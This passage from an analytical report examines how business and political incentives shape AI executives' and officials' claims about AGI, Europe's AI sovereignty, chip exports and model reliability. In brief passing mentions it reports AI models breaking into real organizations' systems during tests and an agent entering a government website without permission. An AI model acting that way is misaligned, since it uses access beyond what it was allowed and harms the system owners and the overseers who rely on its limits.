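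How much this gap matters to customers depends on how capable AI becomes. Suppose a bank saves €10 million a year with the best American model and €9 million with Mistral's, and Mistral charges €2 million less. The bank is €1 million better off with Mistral, before counting the value of local engineers and of keeping its data in Europe. Now suppose the American model becomes able to do most of the bank's office work and saves it €200 million, while Mistral's model, a year behind, saves €50 million. Even if Mistral gave its model away, the bank would pay up to €150 million for the American one.

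A company in Mistral's position therefore gains if customers see AI as an ordinary technology and choose suppliers on price, control and service. Customers who expect AGI soon have more reason to buy from the leaders. A government that expects AGI soon is harder to predict. It might also buy from the leaders, or it might decide that foreigners must not control anything so important and pay for a domestic supplier that is well behind. Mistral can therefore benefit from either belief, depending on whether its chief executive is addressing customers or governments.

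### "I don't believe in AGI"

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, worked at Google DeepMind before he and two friends founded the company in April 2023. A year later he told The New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". He said he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*).

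Mensch was attacking the concept of AGI. He did not say that it was decades away or that LLMs would fail. He expected AI to have large effects, and said in the same interview that workers would have to retrain unusually quickly, "not in 10 years but more like in two".

Hogg suggested that Mensch's wish for light regulation in Europe might explain some of his dismissiveness. The European Union was then completing its AI Act. Mensch had argued in late 2023 that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models, and the French government had taken a similar position. The final law put extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models because of the large-scale harm those models might cause. A company that builds such models has an incentive to argue that fear of superhuman AI is religious, because that fear can be used to justify the extra duties.

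Mensch may also simply believe what he said. A researcher who found DeepMind's goal unconvincing had a reason to leave, and investors who wanted a practical European AI company had a reason to fund him. In that case, incentives would have selected a founder who was already skeptical, without leading him to shade his views. Mensch had little public profile before he founded Mistral, so his earlier statements can't settle the question the way LeCun's do.

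### Eighteen days without Fable 5

By 2026 Mensch was making a much more urgent argument. In May he warned the French National Assembly that if Europe did not have AI infrastructure of its own within about two years, it could end up as a "vassal state" that always relied on the United States for its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat*). He said that embedding foreign models in the French armed forces would do "irreparable" harm.

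A month later, the US government gave him an example. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but left its older models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), carried by ABC News.

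Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it considered the weaknesses found with that method minor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems. The interruption lasted 18 days, according to *造，还是投降？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

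The European Commission objected, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2026) that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Within days the French government announced €655 million for AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) called derisory compared with American spending. The money would cover about four days of the computing bills that Anthropic has committed to pay over twelve months. France had probably been preparing the funding before June 12, since governments rarely arrange such sums in a few days.

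Mensch told Nolan that the episode was "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about". It showed that Washington could switch off a model overnight, but it was much weaker evidence of how much such a decision would harm Europe. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week, and it let very few organizations use Mythos, so hardly any European hospital or bank can have depended on either. An order covering the older models would have done far more damage.

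European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment in models, chips and efficient computing, a reference to the European aircraft maker that several governments backed. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos however much it invested. He preferred that Europe secure access through contracts tied to data center investment and backed by credible trade threats.

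A contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. Röttger's proposal therefore depends mostly on the threats. The investment proposals are also difficult to carry out. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Europe lacks large data centers and enough electricity to run them, and that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years. University researchers also have a financial interest, since some of the public money that Rieck and Kutyniok want would probably go to research groups like theirs.

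Nobody in this dispute had to take a position on AGI. A bank would object if a foreign government turned off even its ordinary payment software. The interruption gave Mistral an argument for buying European that holds whether or not AI is an ordinary technology.

### "Build or surrender"

Mensch developed the argument in "Build or surrender", an essay he published on LinkedIn on October 15, 2026. He called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake" that would cost Europe "what remains of its place in the world", as Constantin reported. Five days later he said that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models, and that applications built on foreign models would give it a large trade deficit.

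Mensch mainly compares AI with the internet. Europe built applications on other people's platforms, and its companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. Mensch expects dependence on AI to be worse, because the owner of a closed model decides its price, what customers may do with it and which versions stay available. Huxiu adds that the internet at least ran on open protocols that nobody owned. It also says that frontier laboratories keep researchers and start-up founders nearby, and that European manufacturers who feed their industrial data into foreign models give away part of its value.

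The €260 billion is what Europe spends, which makes it a poor measure of what Europe loses. Companies bought that software because it was worth more to them than it cost, and European versions would also have cost money. A more relevant number would be how much less they would have paid if Europe had strong suppliers of its own, but that is much harder to estimate.

Mensch was also seeking more capital for Mistral, which planned to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, according to Constantin. If frontier models are indispensable to Europe and Mistral is the leading European company building them, investors and governments should fund Mistral. The essay suits fundraising much better than the remark about God, because few people would pay billions of euros to stay at the frontier of an ordinary technology when they could buy last year's version cheaply.

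Huxiu says that a Mistral customer recently replaced Mistral's models with open Chinese ones (Qwen, GLM and Kimi), running on European servers at half the cost. This is one anecdote in an opinionated article, but it illustrates a real problem for Mistral. Anyone who downloads open weights can run them in Europe without permission from the American, Chinese or French government. If AI is an ordinary technology, price and control matter more, as Mistral would like, but Chinese developers can offer both. Mistral then needs to give customers another reason to choose it, such as Europe's need to build its own frontier models.

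### A few months behind

A company that asks for money to reach the frontier also has to persuade people that it can get there. In late September Mensch told CNBC that the American laboratories' lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next model would close much of the gap (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). Mistral released that model, Mistral Large 4, on October 6, and two days later Mensch said on French radio that the company was only a few months from catching up (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026).

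Mistral's Large 4 was a real improvement. It moved France to third in the world in model capability, according to *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026). In August, Nolan had described Mistral's models as uncompetitive with the leading American ones and even with some Chinese ones. France still trails both countries, though, and may not be close to second place.

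"A few months" can also mean two things. Mistral might be able to match today's best American models in a few months, by which time the Americans will have better ones. Or it might match the models they have by then, which would require it to improve faster than they do. How much the sixfold increase in computing would help with this depends on what its rivals do. If a rival has thirty times as much computing as Mistral and triples it while Mistral multiplies its own by six, the rival will still have fifteen times as much.

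A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. OpenAI estimates that its agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks in the seven months to October. On tasks like those, a company seven months behind would have agents that succeeded half as often. People who find a lag of "a few months" reassuring are therefore relying partly on the belief that AI is an ordinary technology. People who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly think a lead of a few months could be decisive.

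### Do Mensch's positions fit together?

In February 2026, Mensch called warnings of extreme risk a distraction, and in June he described AI as a source of power comparable to oil. In September he told CNBC that the American debate about safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", as Constantin reported.

These positions are mostly consistent. A resource doesn't have to be intelligent for countries without it to depend on those that have it, as has happened with oil. Someone can regard AGI as a myth and also think that AI will become so important to the economy that Europe must produce some of its own. Mensch's 2024 forecast that work would change within two years also fits this view. He seems to have changed his emphasis more than his beliefs, from what AI would not become when he was mainly resisting rules to how much depended on it when he was seeking capital.

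His comments on safety are also roughly consistent. He told CNBC that agents with many tools can "go and do things that you do not expect" and that companies need systems to contain them. That is a claim about bad engineering, and it is compatible with believing that AI will not wipe out humanity. Events that summer gave him some support. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models got into the real systems of three organizations during tests, and an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission. On the other hand, the day before he spoke, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model because it did not meet the company's safety standards, which suggests that the company was not negligent.

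The word "negligence" also suits Mistral. Using it blames particular competitors rather than the technology, which gives regulators no reason to restrict Mistral, which sells its business customers monitoring systems for their agents. A slowdown by its rivals could let Mistral catch up, but if the reason for slowing down is that advanced models are dangerous, Mistral would have the same reason to slow down once it had such a model. Mensch said Mistral had no plans to slow down.

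Mensch's positions fit together less well on whether Europe needs to be at the frontier. If AI resembles oil or electricity, Europe needs a reliable supply, and a year-old model might be reliable enough. His case for being at the frontier holds only if new models will remain much more valuable than year-old ones for years, so he must expect AI to keep getting much more capable, quickly. He has given Europe two years and predicted economic dependence "unprecedented in the history of civilizations". Listeners who accept this warning accept rapid progress, enormous stakes and little time, which are much of what makes people take AGI forecasts seriously, even though the warning is not itself a forecast of AGI.

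Nolan also points out that Mistral relies on American chips and cloud computing and has expanded its partnership with Microsoft, so Washington could put pressure on it too. Around 40% of Mistral's revenue comes from outside Europe, and Mensch avoids presenting it as only a regional champion. European sovereignty doesn't benefit a customer in Texas, so Mistral has to offer that customer other reasons to buy.

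### The Commission's two arguments

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has moved in roughly the opposite direction. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, she said that "some" expected models to approach human reasoning within a year (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). In a May speech published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she used "we" instead of "some". She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that now "we expect this to happen already next year".

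She was asking for more freedom to move money as circumstances changed, since about 90% of the existing budget was committed in advance. A technology that had arrived 25 years early was an excellent example of why spending should not be fixed seven years ahead. A short timeline was therefore useful to the Commission even though it was not selling AI.

In November 2025 a group of scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her forecast. In reply to a request for documents, the Commission had disclosed that it relied on remarks by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose companies all gain if people expect powerful AI soon. Listeners might have taken her for an independent voice, when she was largely repeating what the three executives had said. The scientists had a good objection to the Commission's sources, but the forecast has held up fairly well, at least in mathematics.

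In September 2026 von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift from 2025, when she had described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. The plans listed in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) focus on using AI in health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defense and space, where Europe already has industries and data.

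This suits the Commission, which could not pay for a frontier laboratory. It can coordinate hospitals and manufacturers, and it would rather people judged Europe by how well it does that. But von der Leyen has not become a skeptic about AGI. In the same speech she proposed bringing the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe could help them "pace the frontier", which makes sense only if she thinks the technology is advancing fast enough to be dangerous. Because Europe is behind, it would also lose little if the leaders slowed down.

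Her two arguments are compatible, because users of a technology often gain more from it than its builders do. In the earlier example, the bank saves €200 million with the American model. If several companies sell equally good models and competition holds the price at €20 million, the bank keeps €180 million. If only one company has such a model, it can charge €190 million. Von der Leyen's argument therefore holds only if several suppliers compete and governments let them keep selling to Europe. Mensch argues that Europe can't count on either condition. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on when AGI will arrive.

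The June interruption weakened von der Leyen's case on access, and her speech is in some tension with it. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, she also told the Parliament that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans" (von der Leyen, 2026). Three months earlier, her spokesperson had said the interruption showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. She may have concluded that control over data, computing and industry matters more than control over models, or that Europe had no realistic chance of building a competitor.

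### Companies that buy models, and one that builds them

European companies are divided in similar ways. Max Junestrand runs Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI software to lawyers. He thinks it unrealistic for Europe to build a competitive frontier laboratory and sees its opportunity in building applications on models it buys, according to *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026). Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the European Commission on AI and has chaired Siemens's supervisory board, also wants Europe to concentrate on productivity, Huxiu reports.

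Companies like these gain if models are cheap and interchangeable, because they can then switch suppliers and keep more of what customers pay. They would also prefer public money to go toward helping businesses adopt AI, since those businesses are their customers. They should fear a model so capable that a law firm can ask it for a finished contract without using specialist software. An application company like Legora therefore has an interest in forecasting that AI will be good enough to transform legal work but not good enough to replace its product. Junestrand could still be right, and Röttger, who doesn't sell legal software, also thinks Europe can't build a competitor.

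DeepL, a German translation company, trains its own models. Its chief executive, Jarek Kutylowski, told Politico that "we need our own models, and we need the whole value chain of AI", as Constantin reported. He gave the example of software engineering, where companies now spend part of what they used to pay engineers on AI models. If a German company with a €10 million engineering budget moves a fifth of it from local salaries to an American model, €2 million a year leaves Europe. If AI becomes able to do nearly all the work, most of the €10 million could leave.

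The case for European models gets stronger as expectations of AI rise, so DeepL, like Mistral, benefits from high expectations when it argues for those models. DeepL would also benefit from a European policy that favored European models because it competes with general-purpose American models that can translate. Kutylowski's argument leaves out what the German company does with the work it gets. If the American model produces €4 million of software for €2 million, the company is better off even though the money has left Europe. Whether Europe is better off depends on what the engineers do next.

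### "Europe 2031" and a reply

The most widely read case for much greater investment in AI is "Europe 2031", a fictional scenario published on June 11, 2026, the day before the United States cut off Fable and Mythos. Its authors have links to MIT, Google DeepMind and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, among others. The main character is a European civil servant who cannot persuade her superiors to invest faster. Over the next five years Europe loses its economic and political importance, and by the end the EU is close to breaking up.

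To prevent this, the paper recommends making Europe the best place in the world to build data centers, with special zones and lighter regulation. It also recommends cooperating with countries such as Canada and Japan, and using American technology on the condition that Europe has guaranteed access to models and that the data centers are under European jurisdiction. The paper's story starts from real figures and events, but a story can't show that one outcome is more likely than another. The June order made the premise much easier to believe, but it didn't make the ending more probable.

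Jo Caudron, a Belgian author and consultant, responded later that year in an essay, *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*. Caudron argues that Europe can't win a contest to build the most powerful model and would become more dependent by trying. The data centers would run on Nvidia's chips and American models, and American law would still apply to the companies that supplied them. Europe couldn't rely on any guarantee of access, because the United States could still switch the systems off.

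Caudron compares the best models to a Ferrari, which is of little use to someone planning public transport in Paris. Most companies and governments use AI for everyday tasks that last year's model can do well. He rejects the idea that a gap in capability "translates directly into a gap in usefulness", and wants Europe to focus on adoption, using less powerful models and open weights.

He is right about many tasks. A town hall that uses AI to summarize letters will notice little difference between this year's model and last year's. The Ferrari comparison fails when an attacker or competitor has a better model. Mythos could find weaknesses in software and exploit them without human help, and European governments wanted access to it so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. An older model is not good enough if it misses a weakness that the attacker's newer one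 finds. A drug company faces a less dramatic version of this problem if its competitor has better research agents.

Caudron also claims that no superpower could use its lead in AI as a weapon without bringing down the whole world order. The order of June 12 denied Europeans a powerful model overnight without causing such a collapse, though it was not an attack and Washington reversed it within three weeks. A government can apply a good deal of pressure without going as far as Caudron imagines.

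Both sides also have commercial interests here. Google, one author's employer, would sell more computing and model access if Europe followed the scenario's advice, but that is weak evidence of why a group of researchers wrote it. Caudron advises executives on transforming their organizations, and that advice is worth more if success depends on adopting AI well than if it depends on who owns the best model. Knowing these interests doesn't help determine how much worse off a European hospital would be with last year's model, but someone could find out by testing it against the latest one.

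## Chip makers, software vendors and the fight over regulation

Mistral, OpenAI and Meta all buy chips from Nvidia, and so would most of the data centers that Europe might build. Nvidia needs all these customers to expect that next year's AI will justify using much more computing power than this year's, but it doesn't need any particular one to win or any of them to reach AGI.

### What Nvidia needs its customers to believe

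Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is unusually open about trying to shape the industry's expectations. Nvidia designs products years ahead, and other firms have to build them into their servers and cloud services before anyone can use them, so Huang uses his speeches to prepare people for what is coming. In March 2026 he described this as "shaping the belief system of my partners in the industry" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). He wants customers to be asking what took so long by the time a product is ready.

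In the same interview, Huang rejected the idea, which he attributed to Ilya Sutskever, that AI companies are running out of training data. He said that the industry had panicked for nothing and that models would keep improving with more data, much of it made by AI. This view suits Huang's company, which sells computing, just as Sutskever's view suits his start-up.

But a belief in rapid progress can also hurt Nvidia, because it is the main argument for keeping advanced chips out of China. In August 2025 Huang told investors that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia receives about $35 billion. He also estimated that China could be a $50 billion market for Nvidia that year if governments allowed it to compete. All of China was therefore worth about as much to Nvidia as 1.4 gigawatts of data centers, at a time when companies were announcing plans for dozens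 of gigawatts. These figures suggest that Huang would do better commercially to excite his customers than to reassure Washington, if he had to choose.

He would benefit even more if people believed that AI was improving quickly and spreading to every business, but was not about to become a decisive weapon or escape human control.

### "God AI" in January, AGI in March

On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismissed the idea of "god AI", by which he meant one system that understands human language, genomes, proteins and physics supremely well. He saw no researchers with "any reasonable ability to create god AI", as quoted in Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI “Doomer Narrative” Is “Hurtful” To The Industry*. He said it might exist someday, but on a biblical or galactic timescale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*.

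Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that respected people had "done a lot of damage" by telling end-of-the-world stories, which he considered unhelpful to governments, among others. Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*, which summarizes a Business Insider report, adds that he thought it too simplistic to dismiss either side entirely. Like Yann LeCun, he worried about regulatory capture.

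Two months later, Huang told Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had proposed an unusual definition, an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang noticed that Fridman had not said the company must last. He said an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents for and then forgot, as had happened with some websites in the early years of the internet. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

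The headlines reported the first remark and mostly left out the second. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, noted that recent research papers disagreed with Huang and proposed new ways to measure AGI. Under this report's definition, a system with no chance of running a large company might still count as AGI, but making a hit app would not show that it does.

Huang's two remarks are consistent, because "god AI" and an app that happens to become popular are very different. Both remarks are also reassuring. If AGI has already arrived and its main result is a popular app, the prospect of AGI is no reason to restrict chips.

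Huang makes a more substantial argument about work. Researchers once predicted that AI would replace radiologists because it would read scans better than they could. Huang says that AI now does, but that the number of radiologists has grown because hospitals can treat more patients when scans take less time. He thinks the warnings frightened people away from a profession that is now short of staff. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he made the same complaint in May about chief executives who warn of an AI apocalypse. Radiology is a good counterexample to predictions of job losses based on a single skill. It is weak evidence about AGI, which by definition could also do most of a radiologist's other tasks.

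### Selling chips to China

The United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. That summer the government agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%.

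Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for strict controls on chip exports to China in a January 2025 essay. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could not get them, he wrote, the United States and its allies might have a commanding lead when it mattered most. Keeping the chips from China would also leave Anthropic with fewer strong competitors.

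Huang replied in May 2025 that the controls had failed. He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He wants the world's developers to keep building on American technology.

Much of this dispute depends on timing. Suppose the controls halve China's computing power for five years, after which Chinese chips are good enough that the controls have no effect. If AGI arrives in three years, the controls work during the years that matter. If it arrives in fifteen, China will have had ten years with a strong chip industry that the controls helped create, and Nvidia will have lost its customers there for nothing. A long timeline therefore strengthens Huang's case, and Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake in whether officials accept it.

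Some evidence suggests that Huang believes his argument that losing Chinese developers is dangerous. He told Fridman that the number of computers already running a chip design is the most important thing about it, and that "everything else is secondary". Nvidia acted on this long before China became an issue. It put CUDA, its system for programming its chips, on every gaming card it sold, which raised the cost of the cards by half and used up the company's gross profit. By Huang's account, Nvidia's market value fell from $6 billion or more to about $1.5 billion, and the decision took a decade to pay off. Since he nearly ruined the company to build its user base, he probably means what he says about losing Chinese developers, though he could still be underestimating the danger of what they would do with the chips.

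### IBM's 1%

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, is skeptical of both forecasts of near-term AGI and the spending they have encouraged. In a December 2025 interview with The Verge, *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, he put the chance that "the current set of known technologies gets us to AGI" at 0 to 1%.

He then calculated what the data centers would have to earn. Filling a one-gigawatt center costs about $80 billion, and companies pursuing AGI seemed to have committed to about 100 gigawatts, or $8 trillion in total. He said they would need roughly $800 billion of profit a year "just to pay for the interest", and saw no way they could make that much.

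An interest rate of 10% is high, but Krishna also left the cost of replacing equipment out of his calculation. He said companies would have to replace everything within five years, but he had argued earlier in the interview that only about half the investment wears out that fast, because buildings, power plants and networks last longer. Replacing half of $8 trillion every five years costs another $800 billion a year. Total costs could still be lower, because he expects computing to become at least 30 times cheaper over five years and companies may never build much of what they announce.

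By June 2026 his estimate had risen to 125 gigawatts and $8 trillion to $12 trillion. In Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, he said this would require nearly $1 trillion of profit and, at best, $4 trillion of new revenue, and asked, "Where exactly is that going to come from?"

AGI would be one answer to Krishna's financial argument. Workers around the world earn very roughly $60 trillion a year, so a technology that could do most of their work would need to capture only about 7% of that. The strength of his argument therefore depends on whether he is right about AGI, and the calculation can't be used as separate evidence that AGI is far away.

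IBM gains if people share its chief executive Arvind Krishna's skepticism about near-term AGI. It mostly sells software and consulting to large organizations. Krishna says IBM does not provide *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. He expects these to become commodities within one to three years, with customers switching between them at little cost, and he wants IBM to help them do it. He also thinks companies use the biggest models for jobs that a much cheaper one could do. Very capable models also threaten IBM. Its shares fell 13% in one day in February 2026 after Anthropic said Claude could help modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's mainframe customers still use.

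Morgan (2025) suggests in *IBM's CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise* that Krishna might have sour grapes because Nvidia, not IBM, is the main supplier of AI hardware. Alternatively, Krishna might be "the adult in the room", with long experience of what corporate customers will pay for. The interview gives some support to the second reading, since Krishna denied that AI was a bubble, expected two or three companies to make a great deal of money, and said that language models would unlock trillions of dollars of productivity.

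He is much more hopeful about quantum computing, IBM's own long-term bet. He gave it a 20 or 30% chance of producing something remarkable within three and a half years and said the odds were "really high" within five. Quantum computers had not yet solved a commercially useful problem that ordinary computers couldn't. He may be demanding more evidence from his rivals, since he gives very high odds to the unproven technology IBM sells and almost none to theirs.

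Krishna's technical argument is that language models are statistical, and he thinks AGI will need some way to combine them with hard, reliable knowledge. He was unsure that even this would be enough. The mathematical results of 2026 are awkward for his argument because they came from language models working with software that checks each step of a proof, which is close to the combination he described. Both parts already existed when he spoke. The combination is easier to build for mathematics than for business, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a sales plan is wise. A forecast of 5 or 10% could still be fairly reasonable given this evidence, but it is harder to see how anyone could have known enough in 2025 to justify 1%.

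### Salesforce and the "SaaSpocalypse"

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is skeptical of the term AGI itself. On a podcast in about August 2025, he said he was "extremely suspect of anybody who uses those initials, AGI", and that people had been sold "a lot of hypnosis" about AI, according to SaaStr. When the conversation turned to the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, he called the title an oxymoron, Gizmodo reported.

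Benioff was promoting AI at the same time. Salesforce sells customer-management software, and its Agentforce product automates tasks such as customer service. He said on the podcast that such agents had let the company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 and move people to other work. Kahn (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass unemployment*, reported that Benioff thought agents made people much more productive but were not reliable enough to automate whole jobs.

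Salesforce charges for much of its software by the user, so AI that helps salespeople without replacing them is ideal for the company. A customer with 1,000 salespeople, at $150 a month each, would pay $1.8 million a year. If agents help those people sell more, Salesforce can charge for the agents as well. But if AI lets 200 people do all the work, the bill for users falls to $360,000, and an AI that is capable enough might write the customer its own version of the software.

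Investors call this possibility the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's name for software that customers rent. Salesforce's shares had fallen 28% in 2026 by late April because of it, according to *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Says Rumors of the ‘SaaSpocalypse’ Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Small, 2026). Small also reports that Salesforce had invested more than $300 million in Anthropic since early 2023. That stake is presumably worth far more since Anthropic went public, so Salesforce has a hedge if Benioff is wrong.

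Benioff's remark about hypnosis gives no reason to think AGI is impossible or distant. He made a better argument on an August 2026 earnings call, where he said that models were becoming interchangeable and that most of the value would be in applications, because customers would not choose a model, just as they don't choose the cables in a data center. He had some evidence for this, since the number of paying users had grown and few customers were leaving, according to *Marc Benioff Maintains "There is No SaaSpocalypse"* (Willing, 2026). One customer, the agricultural company Ohalo, had tried to build its own system with AI coding tools, then bought Salesforce's when it saw how much work maintenance and security would be.

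These facts show that the AI of mid-2026 had not destroyed Salesforce's business, but not what a much better AI would do. Ohalo objected to maintenance, which AI agents are learning to do. Krishna and Benioff both predict cheap, interchangeable models, and both sell products that customers use alongside models. They have the same interest in cheap complements that led Meta to give Llama away.

### Apple's puzzles

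In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known technical paper to express doubts about reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. Many people immediately accused Apple of sour grapes, because it had postponed a smarter version of its assistant Siri in March and the paper appeared days before Apple's annual developer conference.

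Models may have seen the answers to ordinary mathematics tests in training, so the researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, and checked every move with a program. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for 3 disks, 127 for 7, and 1,023 for 10.

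The team compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models were ahead, and beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they wrote less, although they had room to write more. They did no better when the researchers gave them the correct procedure to follow.

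Critics found two problems within days. Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a charity that funds research on AI risk, wrote a reply that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* pointed out that the models had to print every move, and that some had written that they were stopping because the list was too long. The models Lawsen tried could write a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. He also noticed that some puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three, but Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving those cases.

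Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Its argument about output length explains only some of the failures. At about ten tokens a move, a 10-disk solution takes around 10,000 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000. That was enough for 12 disks but not for 13, yet the models were already failing at 8 to 10.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues settled much of this by rerunning the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models solved versions with more than 100 pairs, which showed that one of Apple's most striking results had come from a faulty test. Another was at least partly real, because models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages.

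The charge of sour grapes against Apple was weak. Mirzadeh and several of the same colleagues had reported in October 2024, before Apple delayed its Siri upgrade, that small changes to school math problems could reduce language models' accuracy. The researchers had evidently been interested in the question for some time, though Apple may have been more willing to publish critical findings than favorable ones.

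Later work shows that the collapse was not a permanent limit. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They split the task into single moves and had several copies of a small language model vote on each one. The long proofs of 2026 also suggest that the limit was not permanent. The Apple paper is still decent evidence that a single model in 2025 could go wrong partway through a long, simple procedure. It did not test what such models could do with tools or by working together, which is how people now use them.

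### The White House calls the forecast wrong

Doubts about AGI became an argument for government policy in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, and many users found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Sacks, people who believed these narratives had predicted that one company's model would start improving itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different specialties. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

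Sacks had a fair point that no company was pulling far ahead, since the others kept catching up. But several companies can improve quickly together, and his evidence did not show how fast they were all improving. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that GPT-5 managed software tasks that take a person a little over two hours, in line with the trend of the previous few years. Krishnan's claim was too strong, because most short timelines at the time put AGI in 2027 or later, and a mediocre product launch in 2025 could not prove them wrong.

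The timing of Sacks's post was convenient for the administration, which had decided in July to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. News of the 15% arrangement came out the same weekend as the post. Both advisers wanted the world to use American chips and models, and Krishnan proposed judging the AI race by market share. That measure is sensible for an ordinary technology, but it is strange if AI might soon give its owner a decisive military advantage, because every chip sold to a rival would count as a success.

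Sacks and Krishnan both came from venture capital. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had stakes in hundreds of companies with links to AI. He rejected the newspaper's suggestion that he was using his position to help them. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest investors in technology start-ups.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a 2023 essay that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. That year his firm told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes whose reasoning nobody can inspect. This was false, and almost any researcher in the field would have known it. It is one of the clearest cases in this debate of an investor giving lawmakers a convenient but unsupported claim, though the claim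 was about how well people understand AI, not when AGI will arrive.

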